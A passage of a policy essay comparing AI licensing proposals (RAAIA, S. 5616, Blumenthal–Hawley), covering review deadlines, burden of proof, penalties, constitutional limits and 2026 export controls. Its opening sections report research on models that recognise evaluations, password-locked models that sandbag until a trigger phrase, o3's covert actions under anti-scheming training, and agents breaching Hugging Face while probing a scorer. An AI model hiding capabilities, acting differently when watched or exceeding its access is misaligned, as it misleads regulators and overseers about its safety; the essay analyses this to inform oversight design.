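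A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *Certified Safe*, for example, describes "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until someone enters a particular phrase. A dishonest developer could submit one for review and then use the password after release. The regulator's access to the weights would help only if its staff knew how to find the lock.

An honest developer could have the same problem without knowing it, because a model can learn to recognise tests. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and four colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The human comparison group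 reached 92%. The results show that a model could already recognise tests in 2025 when asked to, but not that it would act on that knowledge.

A model's belief that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from its users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became less common if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing the test, so a reviewer who saw only the fall to 0.4% could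 overestimate how well the training had worked.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that the problem extends beyond laboratory studies, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. This is worse for a licensing scheme than an ordinary source of error because, even if a safety case rests ten claims on ten different experiments, a model that recognises them all as tests can make all ten results mislead the reviewer in the same direction.

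A model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. Regulators could reduce this problem by making tests resemble real use, keeping some of them secret and examining the model's internal workings for signs that it has noticed the test. None of these methods is reliable enough yet to rule the problem out. Records of how the model behaves with real customers would be better evidence, but a developer cannot collect them until people are allowed to use the model. A deployment card could therefore allow a small group of vetted customers at first and widen access only after officials have compared the model's behaviour in use with its test results.

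## How an application would be decided

Two agencies could agree on what the same test results mean and still reach opposite decisions, because they work under different legal rules. Four rules matter most: what the applicant has to show or the agency has to find (the standard), what happens if the agency never answers (the default), how long the agency has to answer (the deadline), and how someone can challenge the answer (the appeal).

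The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when the agency misses it. A 90-day deadline puts pressure on the agency if the product can go on sale once 90 days pass without a decision. If the product must stay off the market until the agency approves it, the deadline is only a target, and the applicant has to wait longer when the agency misses it.

### Sixty days to object

American drug law has used both approval and refusal as the default when the regulator does not act. Under the 1938 Act, a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend. The FDA could refuse a drug because the firm had supplied too little information to judge its safety, so the firm carried the burden of proof, but only if an official examined the file.

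In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was weak, but she could not show that the drug was dangerous. For more than a year she repeatedly declared the application incomplete and asked for more data, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. By then doctors in Germany had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the firm withdrew its application in March 1962. The drug still caused some harm in the United States, because the firm had given samples to doctors. *Certified Safe* puts the number of abnormal births there at 17.

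Under the law at the time, the outcome depended on one official's willingness to keep finding fault with the paperwork, and a busier reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days and reversed the default, so that a drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it, however long that took.

The new default gave firms a strong reason to send complete and readable files, since confusing ones only delayed their own products. It also let the FDA run late without legal consequence, and complaints about slow reviews grew until Congress, in 1992, let the agency charge fees in return for target dates. If the FDA misses a target date today, the drug still can't go on sale.

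### RAAIA's panels

RAAIA gives a three-judge panel 60 days to approve an application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. If the panel missed the deadline, the developer would have to keep waiting, because training or deploying a high-concern system without a permit would be illegal. The 1938 drug law also set a 60-day period, but under that law an application took effect if the regulator didn't act in time. thezvi thought the bill should be "a little less blasé" about the agency missing its deadline.

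The agency would score each application under rules it wrote, which would also set the passing score, so Congress would be voting for a list of factors without knowing the pass mark. thezvi did not want officials to grant a permit just because an application met seven out of ten criteria. To illustrate the problem, suppose the agency gives up to ten points for each of the eight training factors and requires 60 out of 80. A developer that scores nine on seven factors and zero on preventing the model's escape would total 63 points and receive a permit. The agency could avoid this by setting a minimum for each factor, which is close to thezvi's preference for more fixed requirements.

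A developer whose application is rejected can go to a standing appeal board, which may consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. thezvi thought this was backwards. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst error, but in licensing a dangerous technology the worst error is approving the wrong model, and the company still gets "multiple bites at the apple". If the first panel and the board would each independently approve a certain dangerous model 10% of the time, the appeal raises the model's overall chance of approval to 19%. To bring that back to 10%, each body would have to cut its error rate to about 5%, and stricter reviewers would also reject more harmless models.

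Abolishing the appeal would be a poor answer, because officials also wrongly reject applications, and a company that has spent heavily on a model deserves a hearing. thezvi suggested easier requirements with fewer chances to meet them. RAAIA also lets a second official contest decisions that are too lenient, so mistakes in either direction can be corrected. The courts would probably add less risk than the board, since judges reviewing an agency's decision usually ask whether it followed the law and gave adequate reasons, and send the case back if it did not.

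### What S. 5616 allows during a review

Under S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill, the Under Secretary "may" open a review after receiving a developer's notice and test results, and must finish it within 90 days. Officials judge the developer's safeguards by the standard rubrics. The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment after finding that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The Under Secretary must notify the developer within five days of finishing the review.

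A model can therefore avoid prohibition in several ways. The Under Secretary may decide not to review it, may find its safeguards sufficient, or may find them insufficient but choose not to prohibit deployment. The bill also makes timely notice a condition of the prohibition, so a developer could argue that a letter sent on the sixth day came too late.

The bill does not require the developer to wait for the review to finish before deploying the model. Section 8(d) requires it to test the model, notify the Under Secretary and submit the findings. Section 9(a) forbids deployment only if the Under Secretary has already prohibited the model. A developer could therefore send its notice and start selling access the same day, with up to 90 days of review still to come.

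The sponsors probably did not intend this. They called the procedure "pre-deployment review", and the bill refers throughout to a person "seeking to deploy" a model, which suggests someone who has not yet deployed it. A court might give those words some weight. But the bill sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model, and courts are reluctant to read an unwritten waiting period into a criminal law.

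The bill gives the Under Secretary a veto instead of requiring a licence, because a developer can legally release a model once it has submitted its tests and notice, and release stays legal unless the Under Secretary prohibits it. A late prohibition might still be effective for a model that customers use through the developer's own servers, because the bill counts providing access as deployment and the developer can switch access off. It would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

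The Secretary of Commerce could close most of the gap, because section 8(e) allows regulations that set timelines for the developer's duties. A rule requiring notice 100 days before deployment would give the Under Secretary time to finish a review and announce the result. This would resemble the 1938 drug law, with a waiting period after which the developer could deploy unless the government had objected. It would still not be a licence, and a later Secretary could repeal the rule.

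The 90 days start when the Under Secretary accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. An official who needed more time could reject a notice as incomplete, much as Kelsey did. That would matter more under a 100-day rule, because under the current bill the developer has little reason to care when the review ends. The bill also specifies no consequence if the review runs late. American courts have generally let agencies act after a missed deadline unless the statute says otherwise, so a prohibition issued on day 120 might well survive a court challenge.

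A developer that receives a prohibition is entitled to an explanation. It can then submit more material and demand another review, which must finish within 90 days of the request. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that used every step in turn could wait about 280 days from the acceptance of its notice to the Secretary's decision. *Certified Safe* estimated in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, so a model cleared for sale on appeal might already be nearly obsolete. The bill has no provision for going to court after the appeal, though general administrative law would probably allow it.

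The Blumenthal–Hawley framework does not specify any of the four settings. Congress could have used it to write a law that made review a 60-day formality or one that let review continue indefinitely. This may be one reason two senators from different parties could agree on it.

| Procedure | Standard | If officials say nothing | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law, 1938 | Safety | Sale is legal | 60 days, with possible extension | Hearing, then court |
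| Drug law, 1962 | Safety and effectiveness | Sale stays illegal | 180 days | Hearing, then court |
| RAAIA | Score set by the agency | Training or deployment stays illegal | 60 days | Board, then court |
| S. 5616 | Risks not "insufficiently mitigated" | Deployment stays legal | 90 days | New review; Secretary of Commerce |
| Blumenthal–Hawley | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

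### When the burden of proof decides the outcome

The standard also has to specify who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion, but there is some chance, *p*, that it would lead to a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is *p* × $100 billion. Release is worthwhile only if that is less than $1 billion, so *p* must be below 1%. If *p* is 0.2%, the expected loss is $200 million, for an expected net gain of $800 million. At 3%, the expected loss is $3 billion, which exceeds the benefits by $2 billion.

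Suppose the tests are honest and competent, but their results are consistent with any risk from 0.2% to 3%. If the developer has to prove that the risk is below 1%, it fails because the risk could be as high as 3%, and the model stays off the market. If the government instead has to prove that the risk is above 1%, the model goes on sale, because the risk could be as low as 0.2%. The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, even though the evidence, the officials' care and the acceptable level of risk are the same in both cases.

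S. 5616 is unclear about whether the developer must prove that its model is safe or the official must prove that it is dangerous. The review asks whether the developer "has sufficiently mitigated" the risks, and an official with inconclusive evidence could fairly answer no. But the official can prohibit a model only after finding that it *poses* insufficiently mitigated risks, which seems to be something the official has to establish. RAAIA puts the burden on the developer, which has to earn its score. Anthropic's 2026 draft instead requires the government to prove the danger to a judge.

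A regulator could also act on its best estimate. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 0.2% and a 20% chance that it is 3%, the average is 0.76%, and releasing the model at once has an expected value of $240 million. The regulator could do better if a further study could show which figure was right. It would then approve the model if the risk was 0.2%, for an expected gain of $640 million (80% of $800 million), and refuse it if the risk was 3%. The study is therefore worth up to $400 million in costs and delay. In a case like this it is sensible to wait for the study before deciding, but a law with a short deadline and automatic release makes waiting difficult.

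The decision depends on the size of the benefit and of the possible loss. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes a serious argument against licensing, which is that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model could speed up work across the whole economy, from reading medical scans to finding security flaws. If the benefit in the example were $10 billion, the acceptable risk would rise to 10%. The whole range from 0.2% to 3% would then be acceptable, so the model would pass regardless of who had the burden of proof. If the possible loss were $1 trillion and the benefit stayed at $1 billion, the limit would fall to 0.1%, and an official who accepted the range would reject the model under either rule.

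The critique is weaker against a delay than against a refusal. A model that would be useful for two years loses about an eighth of its value if it reaches the market three months late. But regulators rarely have even rough estimates of either the benefits or the dangers, and people who expect AI to transform the economy often also expect large dangers.

### Carpenter's theory of approval

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, has spent two decades studying why governments require firms to get permission and the effects of doing so. In 2024 he and Carson Ezell wrote *An FDA for AI?*, a paper on frontier models. *Certified Safe* cites it on the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements.

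The theory behind this work treats approval as a decision about when to stop learning. *Protection Without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that receives evidence over time and can approve at any point. Approval is hard to take back, especially for an agency that cares about its reputation, so the regulator waits until another month of evidence is no longer worth the delay. The same reasoning applies to the $400 million study in the example above. In the model, early entrants and established firms can get faster approvals even when nobody has captured the regulator.

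A regulator's power to refuse a product also affects what a firm chooses to find out about it. Suppose a developer expects $1 billion from releasing a model, and a thorough study of its dangers would cost $20 million. If the developer can release the model anyway, the study can produce mostly bad news, along with documents that a plaintiff might later use in court. If the developer needs approval and thinks the study has an 80% chance of securing it, running the study has an expected net gain of $780 million. A developer that privately puts the chance at 1% would expect to lose $10 million, so it would not apply. The approval requirement would then have kept a bad model off the market without any official seeing it. Carpenter and Michael Ting examined this kind of choice in 2007, since a regulator's mistakes depend partly on which products firms submit.

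Drug regulation is a precedent for requiring developers to show safety before approval. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes the pharmaceutical industry before the FDA as opaque, and credits the agency with making firms invest in research and documentation. Much of what doctors know about medicines comes from trials that firms ran because they could not sell their drugs otherwise.

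A veto like the one in S. 5616 gives a developer less incentive than a licence would to run tests beyond those required. The developer has to follow the government's testing standards during development and run its evaluation before release, but the bill requires no other tests. The Under Secretary can also demand any additional materials needed for a review, so a developer that ran extra tests might have to hand over the results, which could supply grounds for a prohibition. Under a licence, a reviewer's doubts are enough to stop the release, so the developer has a reason to run the extra tests.

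A licence requirement gives developers a reason to keep testing until something passes. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a study by luck, a developer that runs the study five times has about a 23% chance of getting at least one pass to put in its application. The FDA limits this by reviewing plans for human trials before they start, which can take up to 30 days for each phase. *Certified Safe* proposes agreeing on experiments in advance, which should have a similar effect if the developer has to report every attempt.

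Approval works best when the tested product is the one people will use and when its harms show up in experiments a firm can run before sale. A pill stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, but a developer can update a chatbot overnight, and its customers can connect it to new software. The FDA can vary a trial's endpoint, which is the outcome that the trial has to measure. The AI Now Institute thinks AI regulators could similarly fit the evidence they require to the setting in which a model will operate. That would help with a medical chatbot, because people can agree on what counts as a good result, but it would help much less with a model's tendency to deceive its developer.

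### Scores and reputations

RAAIA's most controversial factor is the applicant itself. The agency would score each company's resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to carry out its plans. thezvi took this to mean that a company would not be entitled to a permit "merely for following the rules". Officials could refuse a company that had annoyed them, and he gave Elon Musk as a possible target. They could also shut out newcomers, which have no reputation yet. Carpenter's model suggests that newcomers could be shut out even if every official were honest.

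The sponsors included it because a training permit depends largely on promises, and a company's past conduct is good evidence of whether it will keep them. Fixed rules are also easy to evade. Suppose a developer needs a new permit whenever it increases a model's training compute by more than 5%. It could make ten increases of 4.9% each and end up with 61% more compute without ever applying. An official with some discretion could treat the ten increases as one large change that needs a permit.

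Events in 2026 have strengthened the complaint about discretion. The Center for American Progress describes them in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary programme and included a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. By 8 July, Axios was reporting that the administration had cleared a broad release.

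This system had no published standard, deadline or formal appeal, and a company that heard nothing was wise to wait. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that the controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models even inside the United States. Anthropic could not enforce that, so it shut the models down for everyone. It got the controls lifted through private talks, and Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval for AI but concludes that a formal process would be better than this one, because officials would have to publish reasons that companies could contest.

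The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it was, and this is the strongest argument for writing the procedure into law. It is a weaker argument against RAAIA, which would have panels, a statutory list of factors, an appeal board and access to the courts. Those protections would work well for a question such as whether the developer's plan covers theft of the weights, but they would do little for a factor like "willingness", since a court could hardly say that an agency had measured it wrongly.

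On balance, the danger of favouritism justifies removing reputation from the score, but officials should still be able to use judgement. *Certified Safe* makes better use of a company's record. Its review board would consider an applicant's maturity and experience when deciding how involved to be in a project, so a newcomer would face more checking but the same requirements. An agency could also count specific facts against a company, such as a false statement in an earlier application or a broken permit condition, and the company could dispute them with evidence. Officials would still need discretion to ask for another test when something looked wrong, but they should have to give written reasons and a date for their decision.

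Officials should also have to give written reasons for approvals. S. 5616 requires the Under Secretary to explain a prohibition to the developer in writing, but not to explain a decision to allow a model or skip the review. An official could therefore help a company by doing nothing, and would not have to explain why.

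## Penalties, emergency powers and constitutional objections

Refusing a license works only if the developer obeys the refusal. Under both RAAIA and S. 5616, people who defy one could go to prison. RAAIA would also let the government halt frontier AI work in an emergency. Critics said RAAIA's powers were unconstitutional or close to dictatorial. In June 2026 the US government had two models taken off the market without any licensing law.

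### Finding unlicensed training

RAAIA would have its agency track high-performance AI chips, since even a company that trains a large model in secret needs thousands of them. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that it would become a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" a single covered chip without the right form. One chip cannot train a frontier model, but a registry that ignored small purchases would miss a developer that bought 50,000 chips through hundreds of shell companies. A fine would be enough for a forgotten form, and prosecutors could save criminal charges for people who hide chips.

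S. 5616 would leave much of this work to companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power. They would have to record each foreign customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners and intended location of use, and report suspicious deals. These requirements would not cover American customers, so they would reveal little about an American developer that trained a model without telling anyone.

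Engineers may be the only people who know that their employer has broken a permit condition, particularly if it uses the model only internally. RAAIA protects whistleblowers for this reason, but S. 5616 has no equivalent.

### Prison and fines

As thezvi sets out RAAIA's crimes, a person commits a felony, with a term of 10 to 25 years, by doing any of the following:

- training a system after the agency has refused a permit
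- knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit
- knowingly making false statements in an application, or falsely promising to take safety precautions
- ignoring an emergency order despite being able to comply

Lesser offences carry six months to a year in prison, plus fines. They include using or improving a frontier model without a permit, knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to avoid scrutiny. thezvi thought the felony terms were probably acceptable because prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or defiance, but he wanted to make cheating on a benchmark a felony too.

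He also noticed that the bill punishes a developer less for never applying than for going ahead after a refusal. A company that expects a refusal and plans to train anyway would risk at most a year in prison if it never applied, but at least ten years if it applied and was refused. The simplest fix is to give both offences the same maximum when the developer knew it needed a permit.

S. 5616 has a similar gap. Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to 10 years in prison. But the Under Secretary cannot review or prohibit a model until the developer sends its notice, so a developer that never sends one cannot commit that crime.

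The U.S. Senate bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking any of its rules, and the Attorney General could ask a federal court to stop a model's release. The court order is probably the stronger threat. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine would be less than 2% of its revenue. The company might treat that as a cost of doing business, but executives who defy a court order can go to jail for contempt.

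### Lawsuits by victims

The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office sets no fines or prison terms. Under it, the oversight body would enforce the law, and people could sue when a model breaches their privacy, violates their civil rights or causes other harm that courts recognise. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI.

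RAAIA goes much further on lawsuits. Developers would face strict liability, so a victim would have to show that the system caused the harm but not that the developer was careless. There is an exception for honest error. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company, even one only slightly to blame. Courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model acting against its instructions. thezvi supported liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far.

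Victims can sue without an official's approval, which matters if the agency has grown too close to the industry. But lawsuits are a poor substitute for a licence when the harm is very large. If a model causes $50 billion of damage and its developer has $10 billion in assets, the victims recover at most a fifth of their losses, and the developer has little financial reason to worry about the rest. RAAIA would partly address this by letting the agency require insurance.

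| Proposal | Prison | Fines | Lawsuits by victims | Emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | 10 to 25 years for felonies; six months to a year for lesser offences | Yes | Yes, with strict liability | Yes |
| S. 5616 | Up to 10 years for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | Up to $1 million a day | None created | None |
| Blumenthal–Hawley | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

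### RAAIA's emergency powers

If AI posed an urgent risk to national security, RAAIA would let the government suspend permits, order developers to take precautions, seize model weights, restrict access to chips or stop all frontier AI work. The government could also take any other action consistent with the Act that the Administrator thought necessary against an imminent major risk. Chilson adds that guards could remove people from buildings and that the agency could call on the FBI and federal marshals.

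Commentators disagree about how long the bill's emergency powers would last. Chilson wrote that the Administrator alone could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months. Green-Lowe, whose organisation drafted the bill, replied in a letter to the editor that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them. According to thezvi, the President could declare an emergency for up to a year and would need Congress for anything longer.

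Green-Lowe's and thezvi's accounts are consistent if the Administrator can use the emergency powers alone for two months, the President can continue them for up to a year, and only Congress can extend them further. This is the most likely reading, although Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the shorter figure. The draft may also have changed. A clause that thezvi quotes places these powers in section 11, but he found them in section 16, so Chilson's six months could come from a different version.

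thezvi disliked emergency powers but asked what critics would want a president to do if an AI system posed an imminent danger and Congress had not acted. He argued that the government already had the power in practice to shut down a project that dangerous. His question is a fair one, but it justifies an order against a particular system much better than a moratorium on the whole industry. A bill could let officials stop one model immediately and require them to defend the order in court within days.

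### Whether a licence restrains speech

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called RAAIA an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. American courts presume that such rules violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

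thezvi dismissed Duffield's comment because, in his view, libertarian critics say this about nearly every bill. That may be true of the critics, but courts have taken the argument seriously when applied to software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him that he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, partly because they gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

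If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing law faces serious constitutional problems. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor has to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. Under RAAIA, the developer has to show safety, the model stays off the market if the agency is late to decide, and a developer that is refused has to bring the court case itself. One of the first things a court would object to is therefore the developer's burden of proof, which supporters regard as the main advantage of licensing. Courts also require definite standards, so that officials cannot favour speakers they like. RAAIA would let officials count an applicant's reputation against it, which would be hard to defend.

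S. 5616 is easier to defend, because a model stays legal until an official finds a particular danger. But its test is whether a model's outputs increase certain risks. A developer could argue that the law restricts models based on the content they produce, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech by content.

The best reply to the First Amendment objection is that a model is mostly not speech. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a paper on the litigation risks of AI laws, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, which was important to the panel in Bernstein's case, but nobody reads a model's trillion weights for that purpose. The paper leaves the question open, however, because it treats limits on releasing a model openly or selling access to it as an administrative prior restraint.

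The objection is also stronger against some permits than others. Assembling chips and running a computation look like conduct rather than speech, and a city can require a building permit for a printing plant. But it could not single out the press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. Publishing weights for anyone to download is closest to what Bernstein wanted to do, so a deployment permit for open-weight models is probably the part of RAAIA most likely to fail in court.

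A strong security interest can sometimes justify limiting speech. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The government could cite that decision to defend a law that restricts only help with biological or nuclear weapons, which is another reason to expect S. 5616 to do better in court than RAAIA.

The free speech objection is also a practical concern. The Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, points to President Trump's order against "woke AI" and says it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's political content in exchange for permission to release it. S. 5616's short list of risks would make such demands harder than RAAIA's broader factors would.

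### How much Congress can leave to an agency

In his article, Chilson objects that RAAIA would create an agency that neither Congress nor the courts could properly control, and that the agency would fund itself partly from the fines it imposed. He does not rely on the First Amendment.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down federal laws in only two cases, both in 1935, and it rejected another challenge in 2025. RAAIA's long lists of factors would probably satisfy this test for most of its permits. A nondelegation challenge to the "extremely high-concern" class would be stronger, because Congress would be letting the agency decide which systems to effectively ban, and people could go to prison for defying its decisions.

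The major questions doctrine is a larger threat to most new regulation. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. To meet this requirement, RAAIA includes a clause stating that Congress intends to give the agency authority over the major security risks of advanced AI, and that the agency may make policy judgements about which safety measures are necessary. An agency that tried to license AI under an old statute could not cite such a clause.

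In June 2024, less than three months after the Center for AI Policy launched RAAIA, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*. For 40 years courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Suppose that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Under Secretary had wanted to treat a model's unauthorised actions on outside computers as "deployment" under S. 5616. Before the decision, a court might have accepted this as a reasonable reading of "outside the custody of the developer". Now it would choose the reading it considered best, and the government would quite possibly lose.

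Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so expressly. Judges also still give weight to an agency's factual findings, such as whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. The change mainly affects vaguely drafted laws. A law based on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would need to define "sophisticated" or expressly let the oversight body define it.

People who design licensing schemes usually want a flexible agency because the technology changes so quickly. In the Lawfare article *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, RAND analyst Gregory Smith (2024) called speed perhaps the most important attribute of a regulator and wanted one that could react "in a bold and flexible manner". The article appeared in January, before *Loper Bright*. Despite its subtitle, "Legal Considerations and Best Practices", it discusses how to design a licence and does not answer the constitutional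 objections.

Smith describes separate licences for the data centre, for training and for release, so that Microsoft would hold the first and OpenAI the other two. He also describes a single deployment licence with conditions on how the developer trained the model. Officials would not have to approve the training run, which would leave fewer decisions to challenge in court, but a company that had trained its model in an insecure data centre could still be unable to sell it. Smith warns that a deployment licence would not stop anyone from stealing the weights during training.

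### RAAIA's limits on Congress and the courts

Chilson makes a stronger case about several clauses that would protect the agency's rules from review. Under the Congressional Review Act, major new rules normally wait 60 days before taking effect, and Congress can vote to cancel them. If it does, the agency may not reissue a rule that is substantially the same. RAAIA would let the Administrator skip the waiting period to contain a major security risk, but Congress could still cancel the rule. Chilson therefore overstated the effect when writing that RAAIA would exempt the Administrator from this law.

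Under RAAIA, however, a rule would count as different if the agency changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress cancelled a rule with a threshold of 10^24 operations, the agency could reissue it at 8 × 10^23, which is stricter than the version Congress rejected. thezvi, who defended much of the bill, called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed.

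The bill would also let a court set aside a rule that made the definitions or scoring stricter only if clear and convincing evidence showed that the agency had exceeded its authority or that removing the rule would pose no major security risk. Judges would seldom have such evidence about a technology that even its developers do not fully understand. The agency could therefore win a case mainly because the risk was uncertain.

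Another clause requires judges to amend any part of the Act found unconstitutional so that it reduces security risks as far as the Constitution permits. The technology policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. thezvi thought it was good law because it would have courts preserve what Congress was trying to do. The clause would probably not work, because American courts generally refuse to write new statutory text.

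Green-Lowe's letter to Reason does not address these clauses. Besides the length of the emergency powers, it disputes Chilson's claims that the bill would regulate weather forecasting and make every open-source project track its users. Green-Lowe wrote that the bill explicitly exempts systems such as weather models, though thezvi describes a short fast-track form for them, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption. Green-Lowe also said that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules to them fairly. Neither point settles whether a developer of an open-weight model could ever meet a rule about tracing its users.

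### The export controls of June 2026

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

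That month Anthropic's chief executive published an open letter asking for regulation that could block unsafe releases. Soon afterwards the company released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards for public use. According to *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, the Commerce Department acted within days, citing reports that users could get past the safeguards and use Fable to create cybersecurity threats.

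In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and they stayed unavailable for nearly three weeks.

The order covered foreigners inside the country because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, was more critical. It said that even if the decision was justified, the authorities were potentially legally questionable, were not designed for frontier AI and gave the company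 no due process.

The order was also poorly suited to the danger because it relied on export controls, which could not directly bar Americans from using Fable. An American criminal can misuse a hacking tool as easily as a foreign criminal can. Americans lost access only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. A developer with the same weakness in its safeguards could have kept selling to Americans if it had already verified every customer's citizenship.

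The order of 2 June did not prevent any of this. Its disclaimer covers only what its own section authorises, and another section preserves the powers departments already have by law. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order. They did contradict its spirit, but a company could not have relied on the disclaimer in court.

In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (July 2024), LawAI had already identified export rules and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, as promising ways to do part of a licensing agency's work, but said a full system would almost certainly need new legislation. The 2018 export control law can be harsher than the bills that critics attacked. It allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations, twice the maximum in S. 5616, and exempts most decisions from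 the ordinary rules on judicial review, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim. Bernstein's case also concerned an export licence, so the free speech objection to RAAIA applies at least as well to the export controls that the government actually used.

thezvi was therefore largely right in 2024 that the government could already stop a dangerous model. The June episode weakens the argument that rejecting a licensing law keeps this power out of officials' hands. It also shows that passing one might not be enough, because a president who found the new procedure too slow could go back to export controls. Congress would have to say that the new procedure was the only one, or require court review whatever authority officials used, as the Center for American Progress recommends. Some 2026 bills would instead create a specific emergency power, including Representative Lieu's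 office's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would allow orders proportionate to an incident.

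## Effects on competition, speed and open-weight models

The export controls of June 2026 kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for nearly three weeks. A licensing law would make every covered developer wait for approval of every new model, including the harmless ones. Critics say this would protect the biggest companies, slow useful work, end the open-weight release of powerful models and give foreign developers an advantage. No country has yet licensed frontier models to prevent catastrophes, so both sides draw much of their evidence from other industries.

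### Whether a licence protects the leading companies

In 2023, companies' views on licensing followed their business interests fairly closely. OpenAI and Microsoft made money from closed models, and leaders of both had called for licences, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, a requirement that would work much like a licence. Google also wanted regulation but told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator.

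Most opponents gave their models away or built on other people's models. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged Congress in September to support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which publishes its Llama models' weights, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture the industry. The investment firm a16z, which backs AI start-ups, predicted that AI would accelerate productivity growth across the economy. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen warned that some AI executives wanted a government-protected cartel. Supporters and opponents both had money at stake, so their positions are weak evidence about what a licence would do.

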